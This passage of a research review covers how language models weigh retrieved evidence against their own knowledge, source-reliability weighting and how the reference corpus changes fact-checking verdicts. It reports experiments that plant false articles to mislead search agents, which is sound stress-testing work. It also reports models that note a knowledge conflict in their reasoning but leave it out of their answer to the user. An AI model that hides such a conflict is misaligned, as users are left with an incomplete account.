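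The balance is different when a model is already confident. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) used claims from fact-checking collections such as PolitiFact and Snopes. They asked each model for its verdict several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if the verdict was always the same. Then they showed it misleading evidence where it had been right, or accurate evidence where it had been wrong.

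| Model | Right verdict lost to misleading evidence | Wrong verdict kept despite accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 69% |

All six models resisted accurate evidence more than half the time. The claims that a model confidently gets wrong may be unusually difficult, which would inflate the second column. But Sun and colleagues also found that models generally accept new or updated facts more readily than they give up confident mistakes. A question about who holds an office could involve either, because the change is a new fact but the model may be confident about the previous holder.

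In conflicts like these, a model often doesn't tell the user about the disagreement. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models kept to their parametric knowledge most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Overall, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases on all but one test set, and the most common pattern was to follow the document without registering a conflict. Gemini and the open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

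### Why a stricter test blocks more news

A designer can make the reference harder to override, for example by requiring reports from several independent sources. In a hypothetical case, a system checks six news sites. In the first hours after an event, each site has a 50 percent chance of carrying a true report that contradicts the reference. A day later the chance is 90 percent. Each site has a 10 percent chance of carrying any particular false report.

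| Sites required | News rejected in the first hours | News rejected a day later | Falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 2 | 11% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 66% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Each extra site blocks more falsehoods but also more news, so the best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A system should accept a report when the odds that it is true are higher than the harm of accepting a falsehood divided by the harm of rejecting a truth. For a claim about a drug's safety, both errors do serious harm, so a designer would do better to get more evidence than to adjust the threshold.

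Waiting also helps. When the system requires reports from three sites, the share of news it rejects falls from 34 percent to 0.1 percent within a day, without accepting more falsehoods. In the meantime, the system needs an answer besides yes and no, such as "one site reports this and my records end in September 2024". The table assumes that the sites report independently.

Lai and Huang tested stricter prompts, including one that told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to treat it as the main basis for the answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on events after its cutoff, this prompt reduced accepted falsehoods by 11 percentage points and correct answers from true passages by 16 points, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. For GPT-5.1 on events before its cutoff, it raised accepted falsehoods from 43 to 75 percent and failures on true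 passages from 8 to 38 percent.

The researchers also tested a prompt that warned that passages could be deliberately misleading and instructed models to prioritize their own knowledge. On events before the cutoff, all five models tested accepted fewer falsehoods with this prompt, and accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. Accuracy changed so little because a true passage about an older event usually agrees with what the model learned in training. The researchers tried this prompt on later events with only one model, o4-mini. The share of falsehoods it accepted fell from 82 to 75 percent, and its accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points. That is still a good tradeoff, but most of those questions concerned events the model had learned nothing about. The loss of accuracy could be much larger for facts that have changed, because the model may have learned an old answer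 that the prompt instructs it to prefer.

### Dating, updating and exempting

One remedy is to attach a date to every claim. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals. They showed a model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. The score is the share of old answers when the document was valid minus the share when it was outdated, so a perfect model would score 1.

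| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Dates alone had little effect, but the two large models did almost perfectly when the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying. An author rarely knows that date in advance. When an encyclopedia's editor records that a light is working, nobody knows when it will close. Someone has to add the end date later, which takes about as much work as updating the entry.

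A search system can also use dates to rank documents before the model reads them. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked newer documents higher, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and incorrect dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

Taking the newest page can also fail. It may answer a slightly different question, such as one about a US record instead of the world record, or it may be an old article that an unreliable site has republished. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave leading models web search and asked them about fast-changing facts. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 70 percent right. For the two strongest models, most failures came after the search, often when the model had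 the evidence it needed but other pages misled it.

Updating the reference works well for an encyclopedia or a database, because the new entry replaces the old one. Retraining a language model on newer text doesn't delete what it learned before, and the models that Hossain and colleagues studied sometimes stated the old fact after learning the new one. Recent changes are also harder for models. All 12 models that Ahmed and colleagues tested scored at least 88 percent on medical reversals from years ago, but 61 to 90 percent on recent ones. Only a continuous update could have included Maduro's capture within hours, and that would amount to a live search.

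The last remedy is to exempt fast-changing facts from the comparison. A site could then be marked down for contradicting the encyclopedia about when a tower opened, but not for reporting that the tower has closed. None of these experiments tests such a rule. On events after the cutoff, models with almost no memory to rely on accepted between 72 and 94 percent of false answers. These results suggest that if nothing replaced the comparison, hoaxes about deaths and resignations would pass as easily as real news.

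A less drastic approach is to let the reference's authority fade at a rate that depends on the kind of fact. If a share c of such facts changes each year, an entry that was right t years ago is now out of date with probability

h = 1 − (1 − c)^t

Suppose one in five harbour masters leaves the job each year. An entry that is 16 months old, as ChatGPT's information was when Maduro was captured, then has a 26 percent chance of being out of date. If the source from the closed light example reports that the harbour master has left, that one report raises belief in the change from 26 to 51 percent in Bovens and Hartmann's model. If the system instead treats the entry as 99 percent certain, the report raises belief from 1 to only 3 percent. For the year a tower opened, c is zero, so the entry keeps its full weight however old it is.

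## Does weighting retrieved pages by source reliability improve answers?

Weighting retrieved pages by source reliability clearly improves answers in simulations, provided that bad sources are common and the reliability scores are roughly right. There is much less evidence from real web pages. Even without a filter, language models already give some sources more weight than others.

### How models choose between sources without a filter

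Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on made-up facts so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and were meant to be equally plausible. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. Inventing the sources kept the models' associations with real newspapers out of the results.

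Each model had to choose between answer A and answer B. The measure of preference is a change in probability:

source preference = P(A when the tables name their sources) − P(A when they don't)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 65 percent when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media account. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer because of its position.

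All 13 models preferred a version with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals (private people and social media accounts). Eleven models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Many people would rank the sources similarly, but the experiment can't show whether this ranking leads to correct answers, because its facts are made up.

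The source a model says is more credible doesn't reliably predict which one it will choose. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one in the model's answers but significantly stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction.

Repetition reversed the order. The researchers set a government agency against social media accounts and repeated the accounts' version in three ways:

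| What the model saw | Average shift in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One account's table, twice | 30 points | The account's |
| The same table from two accounts, shown separately | 34 points | The accounts' |
| One table with two accounts named above it | 6 points | The agency's |

Repeated text influenced the models a lot, while the name of a second source, which can be real evidence, had very little effect. So if a search returns several copies of a false page, a model may follow them over a source it would otherwise favour.

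Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to minimize

0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two models' answer probabilities are. The copy thus learned to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table against a government source by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The training used only newspapers and individuals, so the effect carried over to kinds of source that the model hadn't met in training.

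This result is promising, but it comes from one small model on a multiple-choice task with neat tables. The researchers point out that deleting the duplicate would have worked just as well in their setting. Deleting duplicates is harder on the web, where copies are often reworded.

### Scoring sources against one another

A system can avoid the repetition problem by giving each source one vote, however many pages it has. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this in a system called Reliability-Aware RAG. It has no reference corpus and relies on mutual cross-checking:

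1. Give all N sources a weight of 1.
2. For each of a set of test questions, have a language model answer from one source's pages at a time. Replace the answer with "I don't know" if the pages don't support it.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, and pick the group with the largest total weight.
4. Estimate each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match the winners. Ignore "I don't know".
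5. Change each source's weight to Nw − 1, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the weights settle.

Weighting retrieved pages by source reliability is a form of truth discovery in which a language model reads the pages. With nine sources, one with an estimated reliability of 90 percent gets a weight of 7.1 and one at 30 percent gets 1.7, so a single source at 90 percent outweighs four at 30 percent combined.

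When a user asks a question, the program checks sources from highest-rated to lowest until it finds four with relevant pages, then takes a vote among those four. In a test with 1,000 simulated sources, this shortcut reduced the text the model had to process by 99 percent, while accuracy fell from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

The check in step 2 stops the model's memory from distorting the scores. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant pages, it still answered correctly 26 percent of the time, and the source would have received credit. The check reduced this to 4 percent. In a simulation where most sources were bad and rarely had relevant pages, removing the check lowered accuracy from 54 to 49 percent.

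Hwang and colleagues built their main test from three collections of questions with known answers. They had a language model write true and false documents, then distributed these among simulated sources, each of which covered 60 percent of the questions. In the hardest version, good sources were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on one of the collections, Natural Questions, with nine sources:

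| Bad sources | Ordinary RAG | Simple majority vote | Reliability-Aware RAG | Vote using true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting sources by reliability does not improve answers when only one source is bad, because a simple vote already handles that case. With seven bad sources, weighting adds 23 points. On another collection, TriviaQA, ordinary RAG with seven bad sources scored 54 percent, below the 62 percent the model scored with no documents.

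The program estimated reliability from 200 questions without access to their correct answers, and the researchers measured accuracy on 1,400 others, which makes the test fair in one important respect. However, the sources are unusually easy to tell apart.

### When most sources share an error

Cross-checking works here even though seven of the nine sources are nearly always wrong, because each bad source picks its false answer independently from a list of nine. If all nine sources answer a question, the correct answer gets 2.5 votes on average and each false answer gets 0.7.

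Suppose instead that the sources that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer, as websites often do with a popular error. The false answer now gets 6.5 votes on average, and the true one gets 2.5. After one round, the program would estimate that the bad sources are right about 90 percent of the time and the good ones about 12 percent. The bad sources would then have weights of about 7 and the good ones about 0.1, so further rounds would reinforce the mistake.

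A fixed reference corpus works better in this case. If it answers 90 percent of such questions correctly and its errors are independent, the good sources agree with it 82 percent of the time and the bad ones 18 percent. Adding bad sources doesn't change these rates. But if the reference also contains the popular error, sources that repeat the error score higher, and adding accurate sources can't correct the reference.

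The two methods can also be combined, as in Knowledge-Based Trust, which uses the reference only to set the starting scores. Putting 82 and 18 percent into the weight formula gives each good source a starting weight of 6.4 and each bad one 0.6. The two good sources then outvote the seven bad ones by 12.8 to 4.3, so the loop starts by favoring the good sources' answer. Enough good sources could still overrule a mistake in the reference.

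*CrEst* (2025) takes a simpler approach to cross-checking, rating each retrieved document by how similar its meaning is to that of the others. It reports accuracy gains of up to 26.86 percent over strong alternatives. The method needs no test questions, but it would rate a false page with many copies as very credible. Similarity is also a crude sign of agreement, since two pages about a lighthouse can be nearly identical but give different dates, such as 1817 and 1871.

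### A test on real sources

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and had GPT-4o mini answer it from the top 20 results in Google News. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, provided the correct verdicts on the politicians' claims. The researchers checked the account's posts themselves, using fact-checking sites.

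| Source | Claims | Share true | Estimated share true | Verdicts that were right | Right if every verdict were the commoner one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| News account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates rank the three sources correctly, and none is off by more than 8 points. But the method judged the news account's posts only slightly better than a program that called every post true. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of other coverage of very recent claims, which are also the ones readers most need help with.

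The politicians' results may overstate how well the method works, because a news search can return published fact-checks of the claims under test, including PolitiFact's own. If it did, the program partly copied the answers it was scored against. The test also covers only the reliability estimates, not whether weighting real sources by them gives users better answers.

### Setting the weights in advance

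A designer can assign a weight to each type of source by hand instead of estimating it, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon do in their reranking method. Their weights are 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-written text. A bad government page therefore gets the same weight as every other government page.

In a test on 120 health documents and ten questions, weighting pages by source reliability raised the share of relevant results in the top five from 48 to 72 percent. The weights contain no information about a page's topic, so the gain probably occurred because the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from highly weighted types of source. On a subset of four questions, narrowing the range of weights reduced the gain from 30 percentage points to 5.

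The effect on false information was small. The collection included ten documents written to mislead, and their average share of the top five results fell from 32 to 28 percent, or from 1.6 documents to 1.4. On two of the ten questions, their share rose. The test was also favourable to the filter, because all ten misleading documents carried the labels "AI-generated" or "user-generated", which the filter penalizes. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge this, and found that misleading documents with false high-status labels were harder to suppress. They call their results exploratory because they had too few questions for a significance test. They measured which documents the system retrieved, not whether its answers were correct.

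Setting some sources' weights to zero turns the method into an allowlist. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) states that a service can trust a curated collection, but that no such collection covers every question.

### Learning from users' feedback

Another option is to adjust the weights after seeing how the answers turn out. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, give each source a running score R. After each answer, the program updates the score of every source that contributed a document:

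R becomes R + f if the answer was right, and R − f if it was wrong

Here f measures how much the document mattered to the answer. One way to calculate it is to leave out different sentences and see how much the answer changes. If the documents don't support the answer, the program leaves R alone, since the model must have found the answer elsewhere. It then ranks documents by

(1 − α) × relevance + α × R, with R rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

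With α = 0.5, a page with a relevance of 0.9 from a source rated 0.2 scores 0.55. A page with a relevance of 0.7 from a source rated 0.8 scores 0.75, so it ranks higher.

The system stores its scores on a blockchain, a public record that no single operator can alter. Each update costs one to three US cents. The blockchain protects the scores from tampering, but it doesn't show whether the feedback was correct.

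Lu and colleagues simulated six sources by corrupting Wikipedia documents to different degrees. In one version, every source had the same documents. In the other, each source had different ones. The table shows accuracy after 500 questions of feedback, and the ranges cover two ways of calculating f:

| Model | Documents | Without scores | With scores | With no corrupted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
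| Llama 3.2 3B | Same in every source | 30.6% | 42.7–49.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different in each source | 28.7% | 29.9–30.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same in every source | 37.4% | 43.3–46.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Different in each source | 34.4% | 37.2–37.4% | 49.0% |

When every source can answer every question, the system only has to find the clean one. In one run, that source's share of the documents used rose from about 40 percent to over 80 percent. The 49.9 percent result is higher than the model's result with no corruption, so avoiding false text can't be the only reason for the gain.

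When the sources cover different subjects, as they tend to on the web, the gain shrinks to one to three points, because the weighting can rank an irrelevant page from a reliable source above a relevant page from a less reliable one.

No real users took part, so the feedback apparently came from the same answer key that measured accuracy, which means it was always correct. Each question came before its own feedback, which avoids the worst kind of leak. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer. Someone who believes that a tower opened in 1817 may mark the correct date, 1871, as wrong. Sources would then score higher for matching what users already believe, which is expectation-based updating with users' beliefs as the reference.

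### Grading pages by what the model already knows

A language model can also judge the pages itself. *ReliableRAG* breaks each document into subject-predicate-object triples and has a model assess all three parts of each triple. It combines the resulting credibility score with the triple's relevance to the question, and builds its reasoning from the highest-scoring triples. In tests on three collections of multi-step questions with planted falsehoods, it outperformed existing methods.

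The grader can rely only on its parametric knowledge, and Hwang and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of retrieval. A system looks things up because the model's knowledge is incomplete. The model can check whether the tower opened in 1871 only if the date is already in its parametric knowledge, and in that case it hardly needs the page.

The objection is strong but not decisive, because a model may be able to detect an absurd claim even when it can't produce the right answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) argues that fact-checkers leave much of the knowledge stored in models unused by putting retrieved text first. It compared 18 ways of checking claims without retrieval on nine datasets, and methods that used the model's internal state consistently beat those that relied on its output probabilities. According to *On the Fundamental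 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models already rely on stored knowledge for well-known facts and on documents when they are less confident. This is sensible unless a well-known fact has changed since training.

Tests can easily overstate how well this kind of grading works. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gave search systems only false documents. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia, a version of GPT-5 mini still answered 60 percent correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has questions that models can't answer from memory, every system's accuracy fell almost to zero. A grader that does well on Wikipedia questions may also fail on unfamiliar ones. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone testing on HotpotQA should also report how the model does without search.

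A model may know a publisher's reputation even when it doesn't know the fact in question. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five models to rate the authority of web domains and compared the ratings with PageRank. The best model's ratings correlated with PageRank at 0.75. Showing the model some of the page's text usually made its ratings less accurate. With one method, the same model's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63, which suggests that good prose skewed its ratings of the site's authority.

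Yao and colleagues then wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, and used Bing to collect ten real pages for each. Keeping only the pages that a model rated as authoritative gave much more accurate answers than choosing pages by relevance or usefulness. This is better evidence than the simulations because the pages were real and the researchers judged the answers by whether they were correct, not by PageRank.

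It is still a small test, with questions from areas where misinformation is common and a deliberate mix of prominent and obscure sites. The Mayo Clinic is a better guide than a lifestyle blog on whether drinking water with meals harms digestion, but an obscure enthusiast's site may well be the best source for the name of a tower's last keeper. Knowledge-Based Trust's scores were also almost unrelated to PageRank.

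### Search agents

A search agent decides what to look up, which pages to open and when to stop, so it can check a doubtful claim, but it may not do so. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four invented webs with 15,476 articles in total, then placed one plausible false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7. People using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it, though the human test was small.

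Several independent articles supported the true answers, while the false claims usually appeared in only one. But GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page visits per question, barely more than the 6.5 it made without the false article. Cross-checking only helps if the agent looks for a second source. A vote across sources, as in Reliability-Aware RAG, would force the agent to look for one, but Shah and Ozgur didn't test this. They tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may search more thoroughly.

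*DeepStress* separates a page's appearance from its truth. In one condition, every document was factually correct but came from a web address on a list of misleading and fake sites, and was written to look untrustworthy. Search-R1, an open agent, ignored these warning signs and answered correctly about 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini's refusals, at its lowest reasoning setting, rose from 14.0 to 22.5 percent. Rousseau and colleagues count caution here as acceptable, and it would be wise on the real web, where such sites are often wrong. In this test, though, ignoring the warnings did not hurt Search-R1's accuracy, and a filter based on appearance would have removed accurate pages.

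Experiments with invented documents can't show how a filter performs on live search rankings. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which studies manipulated web content, also used stored results in place of live search, and about 30 percent of them contained only short extracts.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) used live search results but tested agents' choices rather than their factual answers. Twelve agents picked products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list, so any remaining difference could reflect the source. Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others, and the agents largely agreed on which. For instance, ten favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

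The agent's preferences for certain sites often outweighed quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent tended to avoid, the agent typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. It did so 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 percent of the time when both sites were neutral.

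None of these experiments checks the factual answers of a live search agent with an added reliability filter. But Song and colleagues' results suggest a risk. If a designer ranks pages by reputation and the agent then favours the same well-known sites, reputation counts twice, and the agent is unlikely to use a better page from an obscure site. Designers might reduce this risk by using the score to rank pages and then hiding the site's name from the agent. When Song and colleagues hid names and web addresses, the agents' preferences weakened.

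## How does the choice of reference change a fact-checker's verdict?

An automated fact-checker compares each claim with a reference corpus, so its verdict can depend on which corpus it uses. Suppose the lighthouse site says its tower opened in 1871. A checker that uses the encyclopedia refutes the claim, one that uses port records may support it, and one that uses medical abstracts finds nothing about the tower. If a system uses these verdicts to calculate a website's agreement rate, changing the reference can change the site's score.

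Most checkers work in three steps:

1. Search the reference for documents that resemble the claim.
2. Select the sentences most likely to settle it.
3. Have a classifier or language model read the claim and those sentences, then answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

### Claims written from the reference

*FEVER* (2018) introduced the set of claims that made this design standard. According to *CFEVER* (2024), FEVER's annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and rewrote them, sometimes altering or reversing the meaning. Other annotators then checked the 185,445 resulting claims against Wikipedia introductions, as *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes. The claims and the evidence therefore came from the same 2017 snapshot of Wikipedia, and 87 percent of the claims need only one page to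 verify.

A high score on such claims overstates a checker's skill. If a claim is in fact true or false, the chance that the checker says so correctly is roughly

C × f × j

where C is the reference's coverage, f is the chance that the program finds the right passage if there is one, and j is the chance that it judges the passage correctly. Writing true and false claims from the reference makes C equal to 1. It also raises f, because a rewritten sentence keeps many of the original words. With f and j both at 0.9, the checker gets 81 percent right. If the reference covers only 40 percent of claims from elsewhere, and their wording lowers f to 0.7, the same checker gets 25 percent right.

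The labels also inherit the reference's mistakes, so a checker that finds the right answer somewhere else loses a point.

### One checker, four references

In *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022) tested how the reference affects verdicts by keeping one checker fixed and changing only its reference. The checker ranked documents with BM25, which scores them by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. It then scored each sentence in the top five documents by how likely that sentence was to be evidence, and passed the five highest-scoring sentences to a classifier. The sentence scorer and the classifier had been trained on FEVER and were not trained further.

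The references were 5.5 million Wikipedia introductions, 77 million scientific abstracts, about two million *New York Times* articles, and the preview snippets from Google searches. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on six sets of claims. SciFact contains claims that experts wrote from scientific papers. Fool Me Twice comes from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write claims that are hard to verify.

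| Claims | Wikipedia | Abstracts | *New York Times* | Google | All four | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 74 | 47 | 55 | 72 | 75 | 38 |
| SciFact | 39 | 60 | 39 | 50 | 59 | 38 |
| Climate change | 43 | 45 | 43 | 36 | 47 | 34 |
| 2016 US election debates | 1 | 1 | 10 | 26 | 21 | 0 |
| Search-engine queries | 38 | 31 | 36 | 61 | 54 | 14 |
| Fool Me Twice | 24 | 9 | 16 | 40 | 41 | 0 |

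No reference was best for every set. Without evidence, the checker almost always answered "not enough information", so the last column roughly shows how often that answer is right. Wikipedia's 39 percent on SciFact is hardly better than using no reference. The debate and Fool Me Twice sets contain no claims with that label, which is one reason scores on those sets are so low. The debate set also has only 70 claims, so its figures are uncertain by up to about ten points.

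When the reference matched the claims poorly, the checker mostly abstained. Across all single-reference runs, it was right on 45 percent of claims and wrongly answered "not enough information" on 47 percent. It confused "supported" with "refuted" on only 3 percent, and gave a verdict on an undecidable claim in the other 5 percent. A trust score should leave out these abstentions, just as it should divide by only the claims the reference covers.

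Pooling all four references beat the best single reference by one or two points on three sets and did worse on the other three. One SciFact claim was that a stem-cell treatment for kidney patients causes more infections than a standard drug. With only the abstracts, the checker found the original study and correctly refuted the claim. With all four references, some of the five sentences came from Google snippets about other drugs, and the checker abstained.

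The best reference also depends on the program that searches it. Fool Me Twice came from Wikipedia, but the checker scored 40 percent on it with Google and only 24 percent with Wikipedia. When Stammbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second checker, it scored 40 percent with Wikipedia and 36 percent with Google. A reference can contain the answer and still give poor results if the program can't match an unusually worded claim to the right page.

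### Wikipedia, PubMed and the web for health claims

In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) ran a similar comparison on health and biomedical claims. Their references were 20.6 million abstracts from the medical research database PubMed, 6.6 million Wikipedia articles, and Google snippets. They left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the checker had to choose between "supported" and "refuted".

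The table gives F1 scores for the supported claims. The scores for PubMed and Wikipedia come from a search that compares meanings. PubMedQA's claims come from research abstracts, HealthFC's from questions the public asked, and CoVERT's from tweets. The last row is calculated from the number of true and false claims in each set.

| Evidence | SciFact | PubMedQA | HealthFC | CoVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
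| PubMed | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Wikipedia | 75.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Google snippets | 82.7 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Evidence supplied with the claims | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| None; every claim called supported | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

Vladika and Matthes conclude that PubMed suits specialized claims and Wikipedia suits everyday health questions. The evidence is fairly weak. When the search method was BM25, the ranking of the two references reversed on PubMedQA and CoVERT. A program that called every claim supported would also match or beat the F1 scores of both references on all four datasets, because most of the claims are true and F1 here doesn't count correct refutations.

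An encyclopedia might help a fact-checker because the editors of a good article have already weighed the evidence, while a database of papers holds early and partial findings alongside later ones. For example, one claim was that regular vitamin C prevents colds. The PubMed search found a paper suggesting that patients could try vitamin C as a treatment, and the checker wrongly supported the claim. Wikipedia's article reported a systematic review that had found no preventive effect, and the checker refuted the claim. The checker couldn't abstain, so a poorly chosen passage led to a false verdict.

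Vladika and Matthes consider Google's lead on SciFact and PubMedQA an artefact, because its snippets often contain a website's own verdict on the claim instead of evidence. On PubMedQA, Google even beat the evidence that came with the claims.

### Real claims and evidence from the web

AVeriTeC, a newer benchmark, uses real claims instead of invented ones. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that its first version has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions with answers from web pages, and added a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. For a claim that US greenhouse emissions had fallen, they asked what total emissions were in 2007 and whether emissions rose after 2017.

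In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report on a competition with 1,000 newer claims. The checkers had to run on one graphics processor, average a minute or less per claim, and use a stored collection of about 1,000 web addresses per claim. A verdict counted only if the checker's evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. The winner scored 33.2 percent, and the organizers' baseline scored 20.2 percent. No checker scored above 10 percent on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

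These scores depend heavily on how a program compares the two sets of evidence. An earlier version of the score relied on shared words and penalized a checker for finding different but equally good evidence. The winning team's paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), lists both scores for seven systems. Under the earlier version, the baseline came first with 0.50 and the eventual winner scored 0.41.

In a 2026 competition, checkers verified claims that combine images and text, and could search the live web. The best of six entries scored 0.5455 (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*). This score isn't directly comparable with 33.2 percent because the claims and rules differ.

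AVeriTeC's organizers use annotators' answers to build its reference, although the claims aren't written from it. They add the pages that annotators used, then search Google with the claim and the annotators' questions and answers, among other queries. Akhtar and colleagues compared queries on 20 claims and found complete evidence for six when they searched with the claim alone, and for 19 with the full set of queries. Someone checking a new claim on the web doesn't have annotators' questions or answers to search with.

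### Stored evidence and fresh evidence

A stored collection also goes out of date. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) compared AVeriTeC's stored evidence with fresh results from Google's AI search on 500 claims. With the stored evidence, their checker was right on 78.0 percent of the claims.

They then looked for claims where the dataset's evidence was outdated or incomplete. Three language models read the Google evidence, and the team examined claims on which all three agreed but contradicted the dataset's label. After they removed 57 such claims, accuracy rose to 88 percent with the stored evidence and was 89.4 percent with fresh evidence.

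Most of this improvement comes from removing claims. The checker got 390 verdicts right both before the removal (78 percent of 500 claims) and after it (88 percent of 443), so removing the 57 claims accounts for the whole ten-point rise. Fresh evidence added about six correct verdicts. If the 57 claims were restored with their original labels, the checker would presumably get them wrong with the fresh evidence, since its own model was one of the three that rejected those labels. Its accuracy would then be about 79 percent, one point higher than with the stored evidence.

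Some of the removed labels may be wrong. Three people examined 100 removed claims from this and two other datasets, and they largely agreed that Google's evidence was better. But the team looked for bad labels only where the models disagreed with the labels, which creates the same bias as when medical researchers recheck only the cases where two tests differ. One of the team's examples is also doubtful. The dataset labelled as true a claim that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks don't protect the public from the coronavirus. The models called the claim false after reading that officials had later reversed their advice, but that reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General had said before it.

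Fresh searches may also look better in tests because they can return the published fact-check that supplied the label, as with the politicians' claims. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence from PolitiFact's own articles after removing sentences that stated the verdict, and F1 scores still rose by 10 to 20 points. AVeriTeC's store reduces the problem by including only pages that were available before the claim.

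### How much accuracy depends on annotators' evidence

To measure how a fact-checker performs without evidence picked by annotators, Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same 293 claims twice with the same nine-billion-parameter model. The first time, the reference contained only evidence that annotators had picked: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for the harder FEVER 2.0, and the written answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The second time, the model had to search all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, tens of thousands of archived web documents.

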